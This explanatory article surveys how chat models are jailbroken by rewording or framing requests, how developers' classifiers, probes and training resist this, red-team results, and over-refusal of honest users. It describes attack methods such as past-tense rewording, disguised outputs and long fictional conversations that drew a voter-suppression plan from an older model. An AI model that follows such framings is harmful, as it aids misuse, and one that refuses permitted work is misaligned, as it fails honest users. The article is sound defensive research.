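A workaround can stop working within weeks if the developer sets out to block it, or last more than a year if nobody does. In June 2026, Anthropic blocked one prompting technique in under three weeks. Rewording requests in the past tense weakened refusals on GPT-4o in 2024 and still did so on GPT-5.1 in late 2025, even though researchers had shown how to train a model to resist it. A framing that fails on the newest model may keep working on an older one that the developer still offers.

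### Why a product is harder to talk round than a model

Most of the experiments described so far tested a chat model by itself. Companies often add other checks, and changing the framing has less effect on those.

A chat model takes the user's stated purpose into account because a helpful reply depends on it. An output classifier only checks whether the reply contains restricted content. Suppose a developer restricted lock-picking instructions and a user asked for the burglar scene. The framing might get the chat model to write a scene with correct details about the pins and the turning pressure. The classifier could still stop that reply, because the scene contains the same details as a plain answer. It would let through a scene with only a scrape and a click, because that scene contains no instructions. If the classifier is good, most replies that get past it won't contain the restricted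 content the user wanted.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says its safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later analysis of how people used it.

However, a classifier can't identify who is asking. The same cybersecurity work can be a legitimate test or an attack, and Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Its Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, therefore blocks much of this work for everyone until the company has better ways to limit it to known professionals. Claiming to be a security tester doesn't help a user get past such a block, even if the claim is true.

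### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published account of how such classifiers work. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explanations of school-level topics and restrict help with obtaining controlled chemicals.

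A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learned from the same content in many different wordings. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation. Harmless examples came from the rules on permitted content and helped to limit over-refusal.

One classifier checked the user's prompt. Another checked the reply as the model wrote it, estimating after each token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply, even if it had begun harmlessly.

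To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000 for finding one. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail. One participant seemed at first to have succeeded on all ten, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

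The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. The team then built a more practical version with new rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, but the small rise in refusals was measured on the later version, so the results don't show that one system both held up to that testing and kept refusals low.

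### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two broad ways attackers had found past the earlier design. Some scattered a request across harmless-looking text. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The output classifier could miss this because it checked only the reply.

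The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they had a cheap classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier.

In the final version, the check that takes little compute is a linear probe, which calculates a score from activations the chat model already produces. This score is a weighted sum, like the projection onto a refusal direction, but the team learned the weights from labelled exchanges and used activations from every layer. In training, they averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word could not mark a whole exchange as harmful.

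The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose an exchange about locks scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier, and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the reply goes through. The probe's false alarm made the company run a second check, but the user doesn't notice anything.

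A probe may be especially useful against framing. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm can stay strong when a jailbreak has weakened its refusal signal, and a probe could detect that harm signal. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test readable framings separately, but they found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier tended to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked best.

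The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073 | 100 |
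| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design. They took 30 hours to find the only serious weakness, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

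These counts are too small to rank the newer designs. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would reveal one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide better evidence, with 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. That comparison is also imperfect, because the team changed the questions and the payments between tests.

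Results from a paid programme also depend on who takes part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final design's false-refusal rate is low, at 0.05%, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a fall of almost nine-tenths. Compared with their own figure for the first design, 0.073%, the rate fell by only about a third, and it is slightly higher than the rates for the two designs in between.

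A rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000 across all the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Some of those requests may have deserved a refusal. But most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology, so students and researchers in those fields are probably blocked far more often than that. The team also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

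### Patterns across conversations

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a pattern across several. A user might ask about the same lock as a student on Monday, a novelist on Tuesday and an apprentice locksmith on Wednesday. Each claim is plausible on its own, but together they suggest that some are invented. The company can notice this only if it links the conversations to an account and keeps them long enough to compare.

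Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledges that this hurts its relationships with customers but says it needs the data to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks quickly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model also refuses a wider range of hacking-related requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring systems take in more context for those accounts. The same prompt can therefore get an answer from one account and a refusal from another. This adds to the unreliability from random variation between replies, and a user who copies a framing that worked for someone else can't see this difference between accounts.

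Monitoring can also uncover organised misuse that looks ordinary in any single conversation. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an influence operation, run for commercial clients, that Anthropic disrupted and then disclosed in September 2026. The operators used Claude to write articles for around 70 fraudulent news outlets and promoted them with more than 250 fake commenting accounts.

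These methods work best against people who need many answers. Someone who wants only one may receive it before the company notices, and they will still have it if the company closes their account.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how long experts take to get past the safeguards of leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on requests about biological misuse.

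The first system took ten minutes to break, because an already public attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours and required a new, more complex attack. Once found, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time on the first system and 89% on the second. The developers had therefore made a working attack much harder to find, but not much less effective.

The extra protection varied by type of misuse and by model. In another comparison, one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. For the same category, one recent model took 30 minutes to break and another company's took five hours. AISI notes that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one kind of misuse. Most of the requests people reframe in everyday use, such as a gory scene for a book, have nothing to do with biological weapons, so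 the longer times are weak evidence about them.

Expert time is also "a pretty rough metric", as Davies, the head of AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work. The ten-minute result partly reflects the testers' knowledge of a public attack, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one. Government testers can also have advantages that ordinary users lack. For example, Anthropic gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks and search more efficiently.

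AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It attributes improvements in robustness mainly to companies' work on defences, rather than to more capable models. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model could be easier to attack if it understood a language or code that a weaker monitoring model did not.

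Parikh found a much closer link between capability and resistance to pressure. However, the scripted users in that study did not adapt to the model's replies, whereas the competitors were looking for weaknesses. A smarter model may hold its position better against an ordinary user without being much better protected against a skilled attacker.

AISI's 2026 results suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. That is much longer than the ten minutes for non-biological requests in the earlier report, although the models differ and the requests may not be comparable. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

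The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The article also describes how a chatbot refused a request about a biological weapon, but eventually answered after four of the lab's experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. These results don't show how often a much simpler workaround, such as saying the request is for a class or a novel, would work on the same chatbot.

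In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate their searches. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, because his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time developers made progress.

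### From one release to the next

Developers can retest a new model with the attacks that worked on the last one. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%, so the share of attempts that weren't refused fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new techniques for training the model itself, so it doesn't depend only on classifiers.

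The figures come from OpenAI's own tests and cover only hacking. OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. If the 91.5% comes partly from attacks the company had already studied, it could overstate how well the model resists new ones. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, and reports that Astra was more robust over longer interactions as well.

The self-harm tests give a similar reason for caution. Newer chatbots resisted two published scripts, but most still gave more harmful replies after a single line about a presentation.

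Outside testing also gives a less complete picture of success than a company's summary. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals with four families of automated attack.

 

In that study, from June 2026, three judge models then reviewed every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but their weaknesses were larger than they appeared from the overall figures. This is compatible with Anthropic's report that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, since a model can have many narrow weaknesses without any single attack working across a whole subject.

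*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) notes that a model update can easily stop a fixed prompt from working, although the paper's own research-themed attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average against three leading models.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

One prompting technique contributed to the temporary withdrawal of two commercial models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check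 nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The public explanation of the order comes mainly from Anthropic. On the day of the order, the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

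According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking for routine code repair. Such requests are hard for any safeguard to handle because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. The user may really want to repair the code, but the resulting list of flaws is equally useful to a defender and an attacker.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because, in its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others can repeat the comparison. It also said that it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers.

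Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic says it will try to reduce. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other approaches to the same task. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

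Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for deciding which jailbreaks need the fastest response. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A typical framing workaround would score high for ease of discovery, since anyone can think of saying a request is for a class or a novel, but it would usually score low for breadth. Developers who followed such a scale might therefore leave many everyday workarounds alone for a long time.

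### Older models stay in service

A fix in a new model doesn't change older models that people can still use. In October 2026, the news site Transformer tested Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic still offered to paying users, after an anonymous source said it would give advice on manipulating an election. Using the source's techniques on a separate account, Transformer got an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterms, a use that Anthropic's policy prohibits.

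The conversation began with an alternative history of Iceland and reached modern American elections through increasingly detailed fiction. Stokel-Walker reports that it ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. That is far more effort than most people put into rewording a request. The result shows that a fictional framing could still lead to a serious failure on a deployed model, but it doesn't show that briefly mentioning a story would have worked.

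It also doesn't show that a newer model would have refused. In Anthropic's simulations of influence operations over several turns, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. Stokel-Walker notes that these figures aren't directly comparable with the Opus 4.6 test. A fair comparison would require running the same long conversation many times on each model, with the user's messages adapted to that model's replies.

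If a framing works on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it will keep working on existing copies. The developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw those copies or put a new classifier in front of them, as a company can with a model it hosts. Users can also remove the trained refusals or switch off any separate monitoring. AISI found a universal jailbreak for one open-weight model in about 20 minutes.

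## Can models look past framing without refusing honest users?

Models can only partly look past framing without refusing honest users. Developers can train a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or to limit what a reply contains whatever the user's purpose. But no model can tell a true statement of purpose from a false one when both use the same words, and a reply that is safe to give everyone may be too vague for honest users.

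### What a stated purpose is worth

An apprentice locksmith and a burglar can both tell a model they are apprentice locksmiths who want to pick a pin-tumbler lock. If that is all they tell it, the model has no basis for treating them differently.

The claim may still be useful evidence. How useful depends on how often each kind of user makes it:

odds of a harmful purpose after the claim = odds before × (share of harmful users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

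Suppose 1 in 100 people asking about locks is a burglar, so the odds are 1 to 99. If 10% of honest users and 2% of burglars say they are apprentices, the claim multiplies the odds by 0.2, and only about 1 in 500 people who make it is a burglar. If burglars learn that the claim works and half of them make it, it multiplies the odds by 5 instead, and about 1 in 21 people who make it is a burglar. Real apprentices who make the claim then look more suspicious than people who give no reason. This would fit one of the explanations Campbell and colleagues offered for why student defenders were refused more often when they mentioned their authorisation.

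Context that counts against the user is usually more believable, because few people invent a bad purpose. A user gains nothing by falsely saying that the door belongs to a former partner who has changed the locks. A model should therefore take such details seriously, even though it can't verify them either.

Older models often failed to look past framing without refusing honest users. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired requests with descriptions of the user. Ordering beer, for example, is routine for most adults but risky for someone who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder. A refusal counted as correct when the description made the request risky, and as wrong when the user was a healthy adult with no criminal record.

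The 18 models refused 18.6% of the risky requests on average and 18.4% of the harmless ones, so the description of the user made almost no difference to the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the risky requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones. Gemma 2 9B refused healthy adults more often than people at risk.

The two sets differed in size (1,507 risky requests and 429 harmless ones), so part of any gap could come from the requests themselves. The "correct" answers are also debatable. Under the benchmark, a model should refuse to list margarita ingredients for a user with depression, or to explain how to light a fire quickly to a user convicted of arson. Many people would find the first refusal patronising, and the second user may just want to light a campfire. Context should sometimes change an answer, but a model that reacts to every personal detail would treat some honest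 users worse for sharing those details.

### Stricter or more discerning

A developer can always stop more harmful requests by making the model refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from a real improvement in telling harmful requests from honest ones. The research-integrity results roughly illustrate its main measure, d-prime.

Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then:

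d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. Discriminability, d′, measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. Bias, c, measures how readily the model refuses overall. It is negative if the model leans towards refusing and positive if it leans towards answering.

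The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, H (%) | Harmless requests refused, F (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stricter | 97 | 27 | 2.49 | −0.63 |
| More discerning | 97 | 3 | 3.76 | 0 |

A company that reported only H would describe the second and third models as equally improved. But the stricter model is no better than the original at telling requests apart, and scores slightly lower.

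The difference matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The original model refuses 90 of those and 990 harmless ones. The stricter model refuses 97 harmful requests and 2,673 harmless ones. The more discerning model also refuses 97 harmful requests, but only 297 harmless ones.

A successful framing workaround lowers H for the reworded requests. If the developer responds by making the model more cautious overall, H recovers but F rises, so the model refuses more honest users.

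### What a system prompt changes

The easiest response to a workaround is to add a warning to the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the effect of such instructions. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Within each family, some prompts were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some also told the model what to do when unsure. Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three commercial models responded to a much smaller set.

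The prompts mainly changed bias (c). Average c was 0.553 with the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with those that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter on all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more, without making them clearly better at choosing what to refuse. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Prompt family had a small effect on d′, which was highest, at 2.46, with prompts that told models to answer directly.

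Discriminability depended far more on the model. It ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the commercial models because each answered only 28 to 30 requests. The set that all 13 models shared contained eight unsafe requests.

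The scoring also penalises cautious but helpful models. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only explicit refusals, so a model that answered a harmful request with a safe alternative was scored as if it had failed to refuse. The judge was a small Llama model, and a human reader agreed with it on only 72 of 105 replies from the commercial models. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives. The shift in bias is a more reliable finding than any model's score, because it also appeared when the researchers analysed only the ten open models and only the shared requests.

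In the research-integrity study, by contrast, two system prompts improved discrimination. Both dealt with a single subject, whereas the prompts in the newer study were general. A system prompt may therefore help a model discriminate when it points out something specific that the model would otherwise overlook, while a general call for caution mostly produces more refusals.

Prompts telling the model to ask about unclear requests raised the share of replies that asked for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. A question helps if the user forgot to say which lock they meant, but if the model asks why they want to open it, a burglar can claim to be an apprentice locksmith.

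### Training on reworded requests

Further training can improve discriminability, although it often changes bias too. For example, the past-tense repair on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised d′ from about 1.2 to 2.3 with the lighter version of the training and to about 3 with the heavier version. The last figure uses a standard correction because no harmful request succeeded. But c fell from about 1.3 to 0.4 and then to −0.8, which is why the heavier training also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. These figures are rough because they count a harmful request as refused only if all 20 attempts at it failed.

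Training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful requests worked well for Xue and colleagues, but such examples help only where the two requests differ. If the apprentice and the burglar send the same sentence, a developer can label it as one to answer or one to refuse, but no number of examples will teach the model to answer the apprentice and refuse the burglar.

### Reasoning about the rules first

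OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, developers give a model a request with the relevant policy and tell it to consult the policy. They record its reasoning and answer, discard examples with unsafe answers, and train on the rest with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself.

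Reasoning of this kind should help when a model has learned a rule but doesn't apply it, as in the research-integrity study. It can still go wrong if the rule depends on the user's apparent intent. In an example from Yuan and colleagues about setting off fireworks electrically from a distance, o3 supplied detailed figures when the question read like an engineering exercise. It refused a blunter request for the same facts, reasoning that its policy prohibited them. One pair of prompts can't show how often this happened, but it does show that tone can change a model's answer even when the model consults its policy.

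### Judging the reply instead of the user

OpenAI's next method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, applies the safety decision to the reply instead of the request. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. The model tries to write the most helpful reply that would be safe in any of these cases, instead of guessing which one applies.

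During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If the subject is restricted but not entirely off limits, it gives general guidance without usable detail. If no safe answer is possible, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. One scoring model rates how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and another rates how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1. The two scores are multiplied:

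reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a policy restricted step-by-step lock-picking instructions. The scores for four replies might be:

| Reply to the lock question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with a few steps left vague | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How the pins work, why cheap locks are weak and where to find a course | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

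Under the earlier method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Under this one, a bare refusal gets very little reward. Adding a story or a job title to the request doesn't make full instructions any safer. The helpfulness score also rewards alternatives that serve the user's wider goals, which encourages the model to look for them.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of an experimental model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour.

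| Models compared | Safe replies with refusal training (%) | Safe replies with safe completions (%) | Refusal-trained model more helpful (%) | Safe-completion model more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental versions | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

Automated grading of about 9,000 requests gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was plainly bad. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On biology requests, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

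In the controlled comparison, helpfulness scores rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. Much of this difference comes from the scale, which gave a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice or a suitable alternative 2 or 3. Scores therefore had the most room to rise where the older model had refused most often. The experimental model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the team thinks these extra failures were probably minor.

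The experiments grouped requests by apparent intent but did not test each request in several framings, so they don't measure how well the method resists workarounds. Later evidence suggests that it does not fully prevent them. In Said and Sani's test, GPT-5.1 was still far less safe when English requests were in the past tense than when they were in the present. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 the same way as GPT-5, wording still had a large effect despite the method.

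Safe completions also withhold some help from users whose purpose is real. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. That advice is sensible for most people, but a licensed professional who needed the calculation would have to do it without the model's help.

A stated purpose still counts under this policy, but mainly against the user. If someone says they want to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. Stating a good purpose doesn't get the user usable detail on a restricted subject. This makes sense because a good purpose is easy to invent, but the honest apprentice then gets the same limited answer as the burglar who lies.

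### What developers' written rules say about context

OpenAI's public Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026, sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection headed "consider context carefully" covers how earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what the user wants. The Model Spec also requires the model to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

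*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises new guidance that the model should adapt to what it knows about a user, but shouldn't overgeneralise, let background override the details of a request or reveal private information. For the lock question, months of conversations about a locksmithing course would be better evidence than one sentence about an apprenticeship because they take more effort to fake, but they still wouldn't be proof. A large amount of context can also mislead a model. Transformer obtained the election-manipulation plan from Claude at the end of a very long fictional conversation.

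Under another new rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test. This matters most when a model can run software or send messages, because those actions can have real effects even if the task is called an exercise.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. A plausible claim that nobody can check is one such difficult case. He also sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's document, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character.

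In that constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. The company suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would work best for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad motives, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. The reasons a sender gives can make Claude more or less willing to help, and a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

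This makes the lock question fairly easy. Lock-picking is a common hobby with its own books and clubs, and a burglar can break a window instead. The best single reply to everyone who asks is probably a real answer, so it hardly matters whether the apprentice is telling the truth. As the possible harm grows, an unverified claim should count for less, which is worse for people with good reasons for asking.

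Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which can differ from what the models do. A reader of either one would struggle to predict Kanke's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 refused a campaigner more often than someone who openly wanted to manipulate an opponent.

### How often honest users still meet a refusal

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically in 2023 with XSTest, whose questions also appeared in the role-play experiment. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger, automatically generated collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Both tests mainly detect models that react to how a request sounds.

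The strongest current models seem to make that mistake much less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a d′ of 4.08 on the small XSTest sample, which is equivalent to refusing about 98% of unsafe requests and 2% of safe ones if the model has no bias toward refusing or answering. XSTest is old and public, so good results may partly reflect familiarity with it. Confusion over a word like "kill" is also only one cause of over-refusal.

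Refusal rates in actual use depend heavily on who is asking. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused very little of Claude's ordinary traffic, but older models refused about one in eight of the student defenders' requests.

Refusal counts also don't include honest users who get an answer that leaves out what they need, which happened often in the checklist study by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues. As developers replace refusals with partial answers, the over-refusal rate will fall whether or not users get more of what they need.

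### How people receive a partial answer

In a 2025 user study by Zheng and colleagues, people clearly preferred partial answers to refusals. The researchers gave 480 Americans a series of requests, told them what motive to imagine for each, and showed them replies written in advance. Each person rated eight replies on qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating they were.

Participants rated full answers highest, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Refusals with reasons and redirections to a safer topic fell in between, with reasons rated slightly higher, especially for transparency. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected. The assigned motive made little difference overall, although participants assigned a malicious motive reacted worse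 to refusals than those assigned a benign one.

Nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom gave partial answers, the kind of reply people liked best. Their training may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues also tested six models that score replies, including several of the kind developers use in preference training, and these often ranked partial compliance below every other form of refusal. Safe-completion training changes that incentive, so newer models may well give partial answers more often than these nine.

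One limitation of the study is that participants were playing a part and didn't need the information, so they could like a smooth, vague reply without discovering that it was useless. The partial answers gave no sign that anything was missing. An apprentice who received one might assume that the model had no more information, or might try to pick a lock with half the method. GPT-5's reply about fireworks was more honest because it said what it was leaving out, which lets the user look elsewhere. The study didn't test whether people would like a partial answer as much if it did this.

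### What people with a legitimate need can do

Plain, truthful context is the best starting point. It made replies much more informative in the checklist study, and it helps the model choose what to include, since an apprentice needs different details from a novelist. But it won't always prevent a refusal, and some true statements make one more likely, as the student defenders found. A refusal doesn't mean the model has judged the person dishonest.

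It makes sense to ask for an explanation if that would be enough. Models answered almost all of the borderline requests that Jordan had rewritten to ask for one. A novelist may only need to know what picking a lock feels like and how long it takes, and a tenant choosing a new lock needs to know why cheap ones fail. Someone who needs the full procedure will often do better with a course, a manual or a qualified colleague, who can also correct mistakes.

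The most direct solution for professionals who regularly need restricted help is to verify them outside the conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individual security workers verify their identity and companies request access for a team. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit uses such as testing other people's systems without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5, by contrast, was open only to selected partners.

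Verification works best for people with an employer, a licence or a professional record. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have none of these, and someone writing a novel has no certificate to prove it. Verification also requires users to give up some privacy, and it confirms only who they are, so a verified user could still misuse an answer.
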